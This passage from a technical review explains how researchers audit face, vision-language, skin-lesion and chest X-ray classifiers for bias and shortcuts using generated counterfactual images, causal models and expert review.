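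The finding about skin colour has a similar weakness. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, it tended to add earrings. A classifier could use the earrings to label these women correctly, which would hide a real difficulty with dark-skinned women's faces. The raters hadn't recorded earrings, so the regression couldn't correct for them. The generator also produces mostly white faces unless someone steers it, and its dark-skinned faces may cover a narrower range of features than real ones do. The experiment didn't include the three commercial systems, so it can't show why those failed. It does show that the portraits alone aren't enough evidence that skin colour caused the errors.

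Other researchers have tested commercial classifiers with altered faces. *Gender Slopes* (2020) started from 64,500 photographs from the web and used an encoder and decoder to make more than 300,000 altered versions. Starting from photographs keeps the real background and clothing, but a classifier may use those to infer a person's gender even after the face has changed.

### Matched faces for face recognition

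A face recognition system decides whether two pictures show the same person, so an audit needs pairs of pictures. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) started with 100 generated faces and made six versions of each, one man and one woman for each of three apparent races (Black, East Asian and white). They then varied the pose, lighting, expression and age of every version, which gave 10,200 faces. They used these to form 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people.

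A generated face has no true identity, so nine people scored whether the two faces in each pair showed the same person. Liang and colleagues dropped the two highest and two lowest scores and averaged the other five to decide whether the pair was a match. All three research systems they tested made the fewest errors on white faces. One system did much worse on Black women than on other groups when the pictures in a pair differed in pose, and all three did worst on Black men when the pictures differed in apparent age.

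This need not contradict the earlier finding that skin colour hardly mattered, because labelling a face as male or female is a different task from recognising an individual, and the edits for race changed facial features as well as skin colour. The raters are again a possible source of error, because people recognise faces from their own group more easily, and Liang and colleagues couldn't ensure that the raters came from different parts of the world. The ratings showed no clear differences between groups, which is somewhat reassuring.

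Having people check every image limits how many attributes a study can cover. In *CounterFace*, Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2024) automated most of the checking. They generated 144,000 candidate pairs, each showing a face with and without one of 20 attributes, such as sunglasses or a beard. Other models then rejected pairs with visible flaws, failed edits or unintended changes. The final dataset has 11,821 pairs covering eight groups, usually with 75 pairs for each combination of attribute and group.

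They ran six recognition systems on the pairs. The table gives the share of pairs that Amazon's commercial system, Rekognition, failed to match at a threshold where it wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs showing different people.

| Attribute changed | East Asian men | East Asian women | Black men | Black women | White men | White women | Indian men | Indian women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
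| Sunglasses | 24% | 29% | 0% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Face mask | 13% | 19% | 0% | 8% | 3% | 15% | 16% | 11% |
| Shoulder-length hair | 28% | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Thick beard | 24% | 56% | 0% | 28% | 3% | 40% | 4% | 19% |

Sunglasses hide part of the face, so it is reasonable for a system's confidence to drop when someone wears them. But they caused many more failures for East Asian people than for anyone else, which is worrying. Even with only 75 pairs in most cells, the gap between 24% and 3% is unlikely to be due to chance. The beard results are harder to judge, because few people would expect a system to recognise a woman once her image shows a thick beard. Ramesh and colleagues treat these failures mainly as a clue to which features the systems use.

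Their automated checks were imperfect. In a survey of 1,583 pairs, most raters agreed that the two faces still belonged to the same person in 95% of pairs. When the checks had accepted a pair, at least one rater agreed 84% of the time, but a majority agreed only 63% of the time. The checks were weakest for skin tone in East Asian women, where the best available model was right 46.7% of the time. An editor might also draw larger sunglasses on some groups' faces than on others, and checking only whether sunglasses are present would miss this.

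### A smile can matter more than age

Vision-language models need no special training to judge a face, because a user can simply describe the judgement in words. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, studied CLIP, which converts pictures and text into lists of numbers and measures how well they match. They used 18,000 faces made by the method of Liang and colleagues, again starting with 100 faces and six versions of each. For an adjective such as "friendly", the score was

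$$\Delta = \cos(i, t_{\text{friendly}}) - \cos(i, t_{\text{neutral}}),$$

where $i$ is the list for the picture and the two $t$s are the lists for "a photo of a friendly person" and "a photo of a person". The subtraction was necessary because even the neutral phrase matched some groups better than others. It matched Asian women best and Black men worst.

Race, gender and age all affected the scores, and Black women received extreme values across different ages and expressions. But the largest differences were between individual faces within the same group. Changing a person's age affected the scores less than changing their smile and about as much as changing the lighting. An auditor who compares ordinary photographs of young and old people could therefore mistake the effect of smiling for an effect of age. An edit that changes a person's apparent race and also slightly widens their smile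 would cause a similar error.

Hausladen and colleagues measure bias against a neutral standard, under which an adjective or job title should match every group equally well. By this standard, CLIP is biased if "CEO" matches men better than women, even though most chief executives of large American firms are men. Someone who wanted image search results to reflect the actual proportions would use a different standard and could draw a different conclusion from the same scores.

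### Changing only the face in a real photograph

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, started with 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. They had a Google image editor make ten versions of each, covering five racial groups and two genders. The clothes, pose and background were meant to stay the same. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the resulting 480 pictures.

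In one test, researchers showed models two versions of the same photograph and asked which person seemed to earn more, seemed better educated or would be more comfortable to approach. They asked each question twice with the pictures in opposite order and discarded inconsistent answers and refusals, which made up 19.2% of the total. The models tended to choose men as earning more and women as more comfortable to approach. In the income comparisons, they frequently ranked Black women below every other group. Gemini chose the favoured group in an income comparison about 93% of the time on average.

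Forced choices make small preferences look large. If a model estimates that one person earns a dollar more than another, it may choose that person every time, just as TCAV gives its highest score to a tiny effect that always has the same sign. Asking about one picture at a time is a better way to measure the size of a preference. When the models assigned each person a salary bracket, they placed men higher than women and most non-white groups lower than white people, but the gaps varied widely between models.

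Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers on their edited pictures with its answers on an earlier set of uncontrolled photographs. They measured how far the answers for each group differed from the answers for everyone, with 0 meaning no difference. For salary, the figure for Black people fell from 19.4 on the uncontrolled photographs to 3.9 on the edited ones, and the figure for Middle Eastern people fell from 25.8 to 2.1. Differences in background and clothing probably explain much of the fall, although the two sets also contain different people. For questions about education, however, the figure for Black people rose from 2.5 to 4.9.

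The intended race and gender were both visible in 97.9% of the pictures, but Chen and colleagues warn that an edit may also have changed a person's apparent age, expression, hair or collar. They tested for some of these problems, including changes of expression, and their main findings held. They still describe the results as differences under this editing method, not as the effect of race or gender alone.

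Whether such differences are unfair depends on what the user asked for. A model that must guess from two faces who earns more has little other information, and its guess may reflect real differences in average pay. But a face shouldn't affect a salary recommendation when the model also has a description of the person's work. In their last test, Chen and colleagues gave the models an occupation and a short biography describing the person's work along with each portrait. They combined every portrait with 50 biographies for that occupation, for 24,000 cases in all. Changing only the face still changed the recommended salary, most strongly for chief executives, where some models recommended much less for people who weren't white.

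## Making a face look older: what else in the picture should change

Audits of face classifiers usually try to change one attribute and hold the others fixed. That works for lipstick, but age brings other changes with it. If the person in a photograph had been thirty years older, their hair might have been grey, and they might have worn glasses. Adding wrinkles but keeping the hair brown tests how a classifier responds to wrinkles alone, while greying the hair as well tests how it responds to more of the changes that come with age.

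### Direct and total effects

In this invented example, a classifier scores portraits for how trustworthy the person looks. The table gives its scores for four versions of one woman's portrait. In the original, she is young and has brown hair.

| | Brown hair | Grey hair |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Old | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Making her older without changing her hair lowers the score by 0.10, the direct effect of age. But if her hair would have turned grey, the older picture should show grey hair, and the score then rises by 0.15, the total effect. The two effects have opposite signs because wrinkles lower the score and grey hair raises it by more.

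If $a$ is her age now, $a'$ the greater age, and $h(a)$ the hair she has at age $a$, the definitions are

$$\mathrm{DE} = f(a', h(a)) - f(a, h(a)), \qquad \mathrm{TE} = f(a', h(a')) - f(a, h(a)).$$

The indirect effect, $f(a, h(a')) - f(a, h(a))$, compares the original with a young face that has the hair she would have when older, and here it is +0.25. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses the same three differences to describe changes in the picture itself.

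The direct effect measures whether signs of age in the face lower the classifier's score. An auditor who wants to predict this woman's score in thirty years needs the total effect, because the direct effect alone would lead them to predict wrongly that her score will fall.

The direct effect also depends on which properties the auditor lists separately. Here it includes wrinkles because only hair has its own column. If the auditor also held wrinkles, posture and every other visible sign of age fixed, the picture would not change, and the direct effect would be zero.

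### Infer, change, recompute

A structural causal model can predict what else should change, in three steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the percentage of a person's hair that is grey is $G = A - 30 + \epsilon$, where $A$ is age and $\epsilon$ is a random term that averages zero and represents all other influences, such as genes. Suppose also that one particular 40-year-old has 25% grey hair.

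The first step, abduction, infers the random term for this person. Since $25 = 40 - 30 + \epsilon$, $\epsilon$ must be 15. The second step, action, sets age to 70. The third, prediction, recomputes whatever depends on age with the same random term, which gives $70 - 30 + 15 = 55\%$ grey hair. The answer to the interventional question is only 40%, the average for 70-year-olds in this model. The counterfactual answer is higher because this person went grey early.

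Changes pass only from causes to effects. Setting a 40-year-old's hair to grey would leave their age at 40, because dyeing hair does not make someone older.

Nobody can write down the equation that turns age and hair colour into the pixels of a photograph. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) uses neural networks in place of such equations. People still have to supply the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and the method assumes that no hidden factor affects two of the variables. For properties that are single numbers, such as age, the networks can run backwards, so abduction is exact.

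Running a network backwards takes too much computation for large pictures, so they used an autoencoder there. The encoder estimates a latent code $z$ from the picture $x$ and its properties $p$. The decoder then predicts the brightness of every pixel twice from that code, once with the original properties and once with the new properties $p'$. In the simplest version, the altered picture is

$$x' = x + \big[\mu(z, p') - \mu(z, p)\big],$$

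where $\mu$ is the decoder's prediction. If a pixel has brightness 0.62 and the decoder predicts 0.60 before the change and 0.70 after it, the new value is 0.72. The extra 0.02 is detail that the decoder missed, and the formula carries it over. Autoencoders tend to draw blurred pictures, so using the decoder's output alone would lose such detail.

Pawlowski and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and brain scans at low resolution. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used a larger autoencoder with many layers of latent codes, which produced sharp brain scans of 192 × 192 pixels. They also describe a failure in which the decoder ignores the new properties and redraws the old ones from the code. This failure may explain why the encoder-decoder estimate of colour's effect on the bar classifier was so far below the true value.

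To fix this, they first train networks to read each property from a picture, then adjust the autoencoder until those networks' readings of its altered pictures match the requested values. In brain scans where they changed the size of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces, this cut the error in ventricle volume from about 3.9 to 1.8 millilitres. But the networks used to measure this improvement had also guided the training, so the autoencoder may partly have learned patterns that produce the right readings without changing the anatomy, much as an adversarial example does. Separately trained networks would give a fairer test.

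### Checking a picture that has no original

No photograph shows the same person at the same moment but thirty years older, so researchers check whether a method is consistent with itself. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) proposes three tests. Let $F(x, p, p')$ be the picture that a method produces from $x$ when it changes the properties from $p$ to $p'$.

Composition tests a request to change nothing. The result, $F(x, p, p)$, should equal $x$. Reversibility tests whether the method can undo its own change. It makes the face older and then younger again, and compares the result with the original:

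$$\mathrm{Rev} = \big\lVert x - F\big(F(x, p, p'),\, p',\, p\big) \big\rVert_1.$$

*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) uses this form, adding up the absolute differences between pixels. Repeating either test several times on the same picture makes small corruptions easier to see. Effectiveness measures whether the change happened, usually by using another network to predict the property from the altered picture.

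*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a method that always returned the original picture would get perfect scores for composition and reversibility. The tests are therefore useful only together, and improving one score often worsens another. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves out composition because it is not well defined for the paper's guided diffusion models. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter version of composition, in which making several changes one by one should give the same picture as making them all at once.

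None of these tests can show whether the hair should have turned grey. The three properties hold in every causal model, so a method built on the wrong model can pass. For example, one generator might turn the hair grey whenever it makes a face older, and another might never do so. Both will score well if they can undo their changes and produce the hair colour that their own causal model specifies.

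### A causal graph for celebrity faces

*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, by Saloni Dash, Vineeth Balasubramanian and Amit Sharma, uses the three steps to audit a classifier that predicts whether a face has the label "attractive" in CelebA. An encoder infers a latent code from each photograph, a causal model updates the attributes, and a generator draws the new face. Dash and colleagues compared the classifier's label for the new face with its label for a redrawn copy of the original, so that flaws in the redrawing would affect both.

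In the main experiment, the graph has an arrow from each attribute to the picture but none between attributes. Changing hair colour therefore changes no other attribute, and the direct and total effects are the same. Bias is the share of labels that change to "attractive" minus the share that change the other way. The table gives results from a sample of 10,000 test photographs, excluding those that already had the attribute being changed.

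| Change | Labels that changed | Share of these that became "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Whole picture brighter | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

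For blond hair and pale skin, the paper's text gives the opposite direction, but the figures in its table agree with one another. Adding pale skin raised the bias for every hair colour. Paler skin also makes a picture brighter, so the last row, where the whole picture was brightened, is a useful control. Brightening changed even more labels, but about equally in both directions, so brightness alone probably doesn't explain the result.

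The same row shows that the measure can miss unequal treatment of individuals, because it detects only a consistent preference. Brightening changed the label for almost one face in five, but the measured bias was still near zero. This undercuts Dash and colleagues' argument that a classifier with zero bias is counterfactually fair, meaning that changing a sensitive attribute would not change its output for a given person.

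To reduce the bias, they trained the classifier further with an added penalty:

$$\text{label error} + \lambda \big(s(x_r) - s(x_c)\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the classifier's raw score, $x_r$ the redrawn face and $x_c$ the altered one. The penalty pushes the two scores together. Bias fell from 0.159 to 0.032 for black hair with pale skin and from 0.154 to 0.012 for brown hair with pale skin. For blond hair with pale skin, it went from 0.077 to −0.041. Accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 82.6% before. The same generator supplied the pictures for training and for measuring bias, so the classifier may have learned to ignore this generator's version of pale skin without treating real people more equally.

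In a second experiment, on age, Dash and colleagues used a graph with arrows from youth to grey hair, eyeglasses and a receding hairline, and estimated the strength of each link from the training data. When they made young faces older and let these attributes change accordingly, the bias was −0.136. Making old faces younger gave a bias of +0.087. These are total effects, and they don't report the bias with hair and glasses held fixed, so it is unclear how much of the bias against older faces came from grey hair and how much from the face itself.

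### Two models that fit the same photographs

The age experiment relied on an assumption that Dash and colleagues acknowledge. Two causal models can agree on all the data, and even on the effects of every intervention, but give different answers to counterfactual questions. Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that observed pictures and their labels almost never determine what a counterfactual picture should look like, however many pictures there are.

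They illustrate this with two models of grey hair. In both, 40% of old people and 20% of young people have it. In the first, age affects hair colour. In the second, a hidden factor determines both age and the chance of grey hair, and age itself has no effect. Since the hidden factor and age always occur together, the two models produce the same photographs. But if we make a young man without grey hair old, his hair turns grey with probability 0.4 in the first model and never in the second.

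We know from experience of ageing, not from the photographs, that the second model is implausible. A causal graph can record such knowledge. A graph with an arrow from age to hair and no hidden common cause of the two rules out the second model. The graph also has no arrow from age to gender, so the man stays male when his age changes, even if most old people in the data are men and most young people are women.

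The graph still doesn't determine his hair colour. Imagine 100 young men, 20 with grey hair and 80 without. If all 100 had been old, 40 would have had grey hair. If those 40 included all of the original 20, the other 20 came from the 80, or 25% of them. If they included none of the original 20, all 40 came from the 80, or 50%. The data and the graph together allow any probability from 0.25 to 0.5 that a young man without grey hair would have had it if he had been old.

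If we also assume that ageing never turns grey hair brown, the probability must be 0.25. This assumption rules out Pan and Bareinboim's first model, which gives a probability of 0.4, because in that model 12 of the 20 men who were grey when young would not have been grey when old.

This range can be wide enough to leave even the sign of the effect unknown. If the woman in the invented example would have gone grey with probability $q$, the expected total effect on her score is $-0.10 + 0.25q$. With $q$ between 0.25 and 0.5, the effect lies between −0.0375 and +0.025.

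Properties missing from the graph cause a further problem. Suppose half of young people and half of old people smile. In one model, ageing doesn't change whether a person smiles. In another, it makes smiling people serious and serious people smile. Both models again produce the same distribution of photographs. Pan and Bareinboim therefore offer a limited guarantee, which covers only the properties that the user lists as important. A generator that fits the data and obeys the graph will keep the probabilities for those properties within the range that the data and graph allow, but the picture may not be correct.

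Pan and Bareinboim tested this on coloured digits, some with a blue bar across the top. In these data, larger digits were less likely to have a bar and more likely to be red, but the digit did not affect the colour. Changing a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should therefore leave it red, and the bar should disappear with a probability of at least 0.66. Their generator stayed within this range in all four runs, but the three methods they compared it with did not. One often changed the colour, and another always kept the bar.

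The theorem limits what we can know about the altered picture, not about the classifier. Once someone specifies that the picture should show an old face with brown hair, running the classifier on it gives a definite answer. The uncertainty is about what this person would really have looked like.

### How often a change is enough

The uncertainty about hair also matters less if the classifier hardly responds to hair. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, show this by calculating a range for the classifier's output. They score each concept by its probability of sufficiency,

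$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(\hat{y}_{do(c=1)} = 1 \;\big|\; c = 0,\ \hat{y} = 0\big).$$

Here $c$ is the concept and $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's label. For pictures that lack both the concept and the target label, the formula gives the probability that adding the concept would produce the label.

Bjøru and colleagues use the example of a classifier that labels CelebA faces as young or old. Among faces it labelled young, adding grey hair was enough to change the label with probability 0.318 (0.580 for men and 0.181 for women), while adding glasses was enough with probability only 0.002. They warn that their generator drew grey hair rather badly, which may have affected the result, and it may have drawn grey hair differently on men and women.

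Making the person old scored 0.972 when hair and glasses could change with age, and 0.966 when they stayed fixed. All the causal models that fit the data and the graph gave a score between 0.970 and 0.973. The range is narrow because an old face was nearly always enough on its own.

For one woman, however, the result depended on whether hair and glasses could change with age. The classifier still labelled her young after the generator aged her face, but labelled her old if she also had grey hair, glasses or both. So the probability that ageing would change her label was 0 with hair and glasses fixed. When they could change with age, it was 0.121, and the possible range was 0.121 to 0.138.

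A second classifier, for attractiveness, shows how these scores differ from TCAV's. Among women labelled unattractive, arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995. But for the young women in that group, adding arched eyebrows changed the label with probability 0.034. The two groups differ slightly, but TCAV also ignores the size of an effect and can give misleading scores when features are correlated, as with the coloured bars.

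The ranges cover uncertainty about the equations but not about the graph. Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to help choose the direction of the arrows, and one of the resulting arrows runs from gender to smiling. They concede that this may not be a true causal process. A wrong arrow could move the answer outside the stated range.

### Classifiers designed to answer the question

A designer can build a classifier for which the uncertain features don't matter, instead of estimating what the picture would have shown. *From Black-box to Causal-box*, a May 2025 report by Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, works out which designs allow this. It calls a type of model causally interpretable for a question if any two models of that type that agree on all the observed data also give the same counterfactual answer.

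Their example is a model that judges attractiveness from three named features: gender, smiling and high cheekbones. Smiling affects how high the cheekbones look. Suppose the model answers "attractive" if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones, and the photograph shows someone with both. Would the answer have been the same without the smile? That depends on whether the cheekbones would still have looked high. Two causal models that fit the same data give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. (The paper prints 0.2 for the first, but its own parameters give 0.3.)

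Hwang and colleagues prove that a model can be used to answer "what if $W$ had been different?" if and only if every feature it uses is either part of $W$ or unaffected by $W$. A model that uses only gender and smiling meets this condition. To answer the question, the program reads both features from the photograph, replaces "smiling" with "not smiling", and reruns the last stage. This requires no altered picture, and the designer needs to know only what smiling affects, not the whole causal graph.

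An ordinary image classifier never passes the test, because it uses the pixels and every property affects them. This doesn't invalidate the experiments with coloured bars, because the theorem applies when researchers have only the classifier and observed data, and in those experiments they also had the program that drew the pictures.

Leaving out features can make a model less accurate. Hwang and colleagues trained four models on digits with coloured strokes and bars, where the digit affected whether there was a bar. The model that used digit, colour and bar was the most accurate, but its estimated answers about changing the digit were badly wrong. A model that left out the bar could be used to answer those questions but was less accurate. All four models could be used to answer questions about changing the colour, which affected neither of the other features.

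For questions about age, the same rule would forbid the classifier from using hair colour or glasses. The total and direct effects of age on its score would then be equal, because grey hair could no longer change the score.

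## Skin-lesion and X-ray classifiers examined with generated images

Phone apps that check for skin cancer weren't designed to answer counterfactual questions. They work directly from pixels, and nobody planted a flaw in them, so an auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for. The auditor also needs help describing how two pictures of a mole differ, because most people can't tell which details matter medically.

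*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audits how five classifiers distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. The researchers extracted two of them, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, from the installation files of phone apps. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier, and ModelDerm is an early version of a system later approved in Europe. The researchers built the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, as a smaller copy of the model that won a 2020 competition.

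The researchers used 20,260 dermoscopic pictures, taken through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers, and 889 ordinary photographs. They also tested the classifiers on 282 photographs that could not have been in any classifier's training data, and no classifier did well.

### Two versions of the same mole

For each classifier $f$ and each kind of picture, DeGrave and colleagues trained a generator $G$. It receives a picture $x$ and a number $c$ from 0 to 9, which requests a malignancy score in one of ten ranges (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). Training pushes the generator towards two conditions:

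$$f(G(x, c)) \approx \frac{c}{10} + 0.05, \qquad G\big(G(x, c),\, b\big) \approx x,$$

where $b$ is the range that contains the classifier's score for the original. Under the first condition, the classifier gives the altered picture the requested score. Under the second, the generator can undo its own change, which discourages it from discarding the original lesion. As with BlobGAN, the generator also trains against a network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones, called the discriminator.

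In an earlier version of the technique, the discriminator compared each generated picture with real pictures that had the requested score. Suppose lesions with high scores often appear beside a ruler. Drawing a ruler would then help a generated picture pass as real, even if the classifier ignored rulers. DeGrave and colleagues removed this advantage by having the discriminator compare generated pictures with all real ones. Their claim that every difference between the altered pictures therefore matters to the classifier is too strong, because they acknowledge elsewhere that the generator may merge skin tone with lighting. If it changes both together, it's possible that only one affects the score.

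The researchers made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each original image and compared the two versions with each other. If the generator blurred every picture slightly, both versions would be blurred, so the blur would not be mistaken for a sign of cancer.

### What the dermatologists noticed

Two dermatologists rejected pictures with visible flaws, and the study kept only lesions whose altered versions were usable for all five classifiers. This left 100 dermoscopic pictures and 92 photographs, each with one pair per classifier, for a total of 960 pairs. The dermatologists didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which version it had scored as malignant. For each pair, they chose the picture that looked more like melanoma and then described the differences, at first in their own words and later with a list compiled from those descriptions. Twenty pairs took about half an hour,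 so all 960 would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

| Difference | Version with more of it | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic pictures | yes |
| More colours in the lesion | usually malignant | yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | malignant, mainly for SIIM-ISIC | yes |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | depends on the classifier | not in diagnostic guidelines |
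| Hair | usually benign in dermoscopic pictures, sometimes malignant in photographs | no |
| Pinker surrounding skin | depends on the classifier | no |
| Darker surrounding skin | malignant in photographs | no |

For every classifier, the most common difference was a darker lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. In dermoscopic pictures, ModelDerm associated darkness with harmless lesions. It had never been trained on such pictures, which may explain the association.

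It is not always clear which features are irrelevant. DeGrave's dissertation revising the audit, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), cites evidence that sun-damaged skin surrounds melanomas more often than it surrounds harmless moles. A classifier that treats brown spots as evidence of melanoma may therefore be using a real signal, but one that treats them as evidence against melanoma probably isn't.

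The classifiers' use of hair is harder to justify. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a senior member of the team, suggests that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain some of the results on photographs, but in dermoscopic images hair was usually associated with a "benign" prediction.

The method may also have missed some features that the classifiers relied on. DeGrave notes that similar generators struggle to make large changes to shape, so the generators used here may rarely have changed a lesion's size. The dermatologists might then never have seen size change, even if a classifier relied heavily on it.

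### Making every picture pinker

DeGrave and colleagues checked one finding without a generator by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic pictures with a formula and running the classifiers again. As in the generated pairs, pinker pictures received more benign scores from DeepDerm and more malignant scores from Scanoma. The test confirmed that colour itself affected the scores, and a change of lighting or camera settings could have the same effect in practice.

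The test also shows that how often a difference appears is a poor measure of its effect. The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the colour shift changed DeepDerm's output the most, lowering it by 0.17 on average. The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether a feature mattered and in which direction, but differed in how often they noted it.

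Most of the other features have no such confirmation, because no formula can add a blue-white veil. Darker surrounding skin is the most worrying of these features, since it could mean that a classifier is more likely to call a lesion malignant on a dark-skinned person. It could also reflect shadows or camera exposure. According to the 2023 version of the audit, the altered pictures can't separate these explanations. DeGrave reports further experiments that changed the brightness of whole pictures, but the results depended on the method used. Photographing the same lesion under different lights would at least make it possible to measure the effect of lighting.

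### Training the generator with the classifier

The dermatology generators changed several visible features at once, so the dermatologists had to separate the changes by eye. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, a method that looks for controls that each change one visible feature. It builds on StyleGAN2, a generative model with many internal numbers that tend to control separate properties, such as the size of a cat's pupils.

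An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns only to make realistic pictures, so it may leave out a tiny mark that matters to a classifier. StylEx trains an encoder and the generator around a fixed classifier $C$. Together they redraw a real picture $x$ as a copy $x'$, with the classifier's output $C(x)$ as an extra input to the generator. Besides the usual penalties for unrealistic or inaccurate copies, the training includes

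$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\big],$$

which measures how far the classifier's output for the copy is from its output for the original. Suppose the classifier gives a retina a 90% probability of disease. If it gives the copy 85%, the penalty is about 0.01. If the copy has lost the signs of disease and gets 20%, the penalty is about 1.36, so the generator has a strong reason to draw them.

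After training, a search moves each control up and down in many pictures and measures the average change in the classifier's score. It selects the control with the largest effect, sets aside the pictures for which that control was enough, and repeats this on the rest. The table shows how often changing up to ten controls flipped the label, for generators trained with and without the classifier.

| Classifier | Without the classifier in training | With it |
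|---|---|---|
| Young or old face | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retina with or without diabetic swelling | 0.0% | 100% |

The extra training made little difference for faces, because any good face generator already draws wrinkles and glasses, but it was essential for retinas. Without it, the classifier labelled all the generated retinas healthy, which means the generator had erased the signs of disease just by copying the pictures. An auditor who compared such a copy with the original photograph could mistake this loss for the effect of an edit.

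The 100% figure alone doesn't rule out adversarial patterns, but the strongest retinal controls also matched known signs of the disease, which is better evidence that the generator had learned to depict the disease.

### Eyeliner and low haemoglobin

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues applied StylEx at Google to eight medical and demographic predictions from eye photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. A panel of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and doctors discussed what each control changed and why the classifier might respond to it. An ophthalmologist covered both kinds of eye image, and a chest radiologist the X-rays.

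Some controls matched textbook signs of disease. Adding the spoke-like marks of one type of cataract raised the predicted probability of cataract, and enlarging the heart raised the predicted probability that an X-ray was abnormal. Other controls probably reflected which people were in the data and how the images were taken.

Thicker eyeliner raised the classifier's predicted probability that the patient had low levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. It also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a clue to sex and age.

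The classifier was more likely to label darker, over-exposed X-rays as abnormal. (The paper's abstract calls them underexposed, but its results describe darker images from over-exposure.) Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to stand, and exposure varies more on those machines. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise the circumstances in which doctors X-ray very sick people.

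The panel's most surprising case involved a pale ring at the edge of the cornea, which becomes more common with age. A thicker ring lowered the predicted probability of high blood sugar, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a diabetic eye disease screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained may have been unusually healthy.

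These explanations are plausible, but the panel proposed them after seeing the results. Another classifier predicted from X-rays whether patients were Black, and higher collarbones made that prediction less likely. The panel would have expected the opposite, because high collarbones suggest a portable X-ray and Black patients are hospitalised more often. It then noted that white patients were overrepresented among the portable X-rays in this dataset. Reasoning that can account for either result needs a separate test. Lang and colleagues suggest training separate classifiers for portable and standard X-rays to address the exposure problem, which would also test both explanations.

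The researchers say that their method wasn't designed to establish causes. This caution applies mainly to the links between features and health. The edits do test what causes the classifier's output, provided that each control changes only what the expert panel thinks it changes. However, the panel sometimes couldn't describe the change at all.

### Taking the drain out of an X-ray

When air escapes into the space around a lung and the lung collapses, doctors may insert a drain to let the air out. DeGrave describes earlier studies in which chest X-ray classifiers meant to detect this condition relied on the drain as a shortcut. Such a classifier would do worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, because patients whose doctors had not yet found the problem would not have a drain.

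Those studies found the shortcut by comparing groups of patients, without editing any images. But patients with and without drains may also differ in how badly the lung has collapsed. Erasing the drain from an X-ray and running the classifier again would separate the drain's effect on the output from the effect of a more severe collapse.

The edit should remove only the chest drain and leave the lung unchanged, even though the lung might have looked more collapsed if doctors had never inserted the drain. A generator might also erase the faint line that marks the edge of the collapsed lung. The score would then fall because the sign of disease had disappeared, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the fall to the drain's removal. If the score stays high, the classifier may still use drains, because the collapsed lung alone may be enough to keep it there.

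Diffusion-based searches are now fast enough to make such edits in large numbers, but the edits are not necessarily reliable. On the simple drawings of squares used by Bender and Morik, FastDiME produced about three pictures a second, while DiME needed about 50 seconds for one. Only 6.5% of FastDiME's pictures flipped the predictions of both the classifier and its independently trained copy. Results may be better on X-rays, but an auditor would have to check.

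Researchers can sometimes test a classifier without editing images. Surgeons mark skin with a violet dye, and researchers suspected that an approved skin-cancer classifier was responding to it. According to DeGrave, they compared the classifier's outputs on photographs taken before and after someone applied the dye to the patient's skin. Because no generator was involved, none could have added or removed signs of cancer.

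### Explaining why a scan looked healthy

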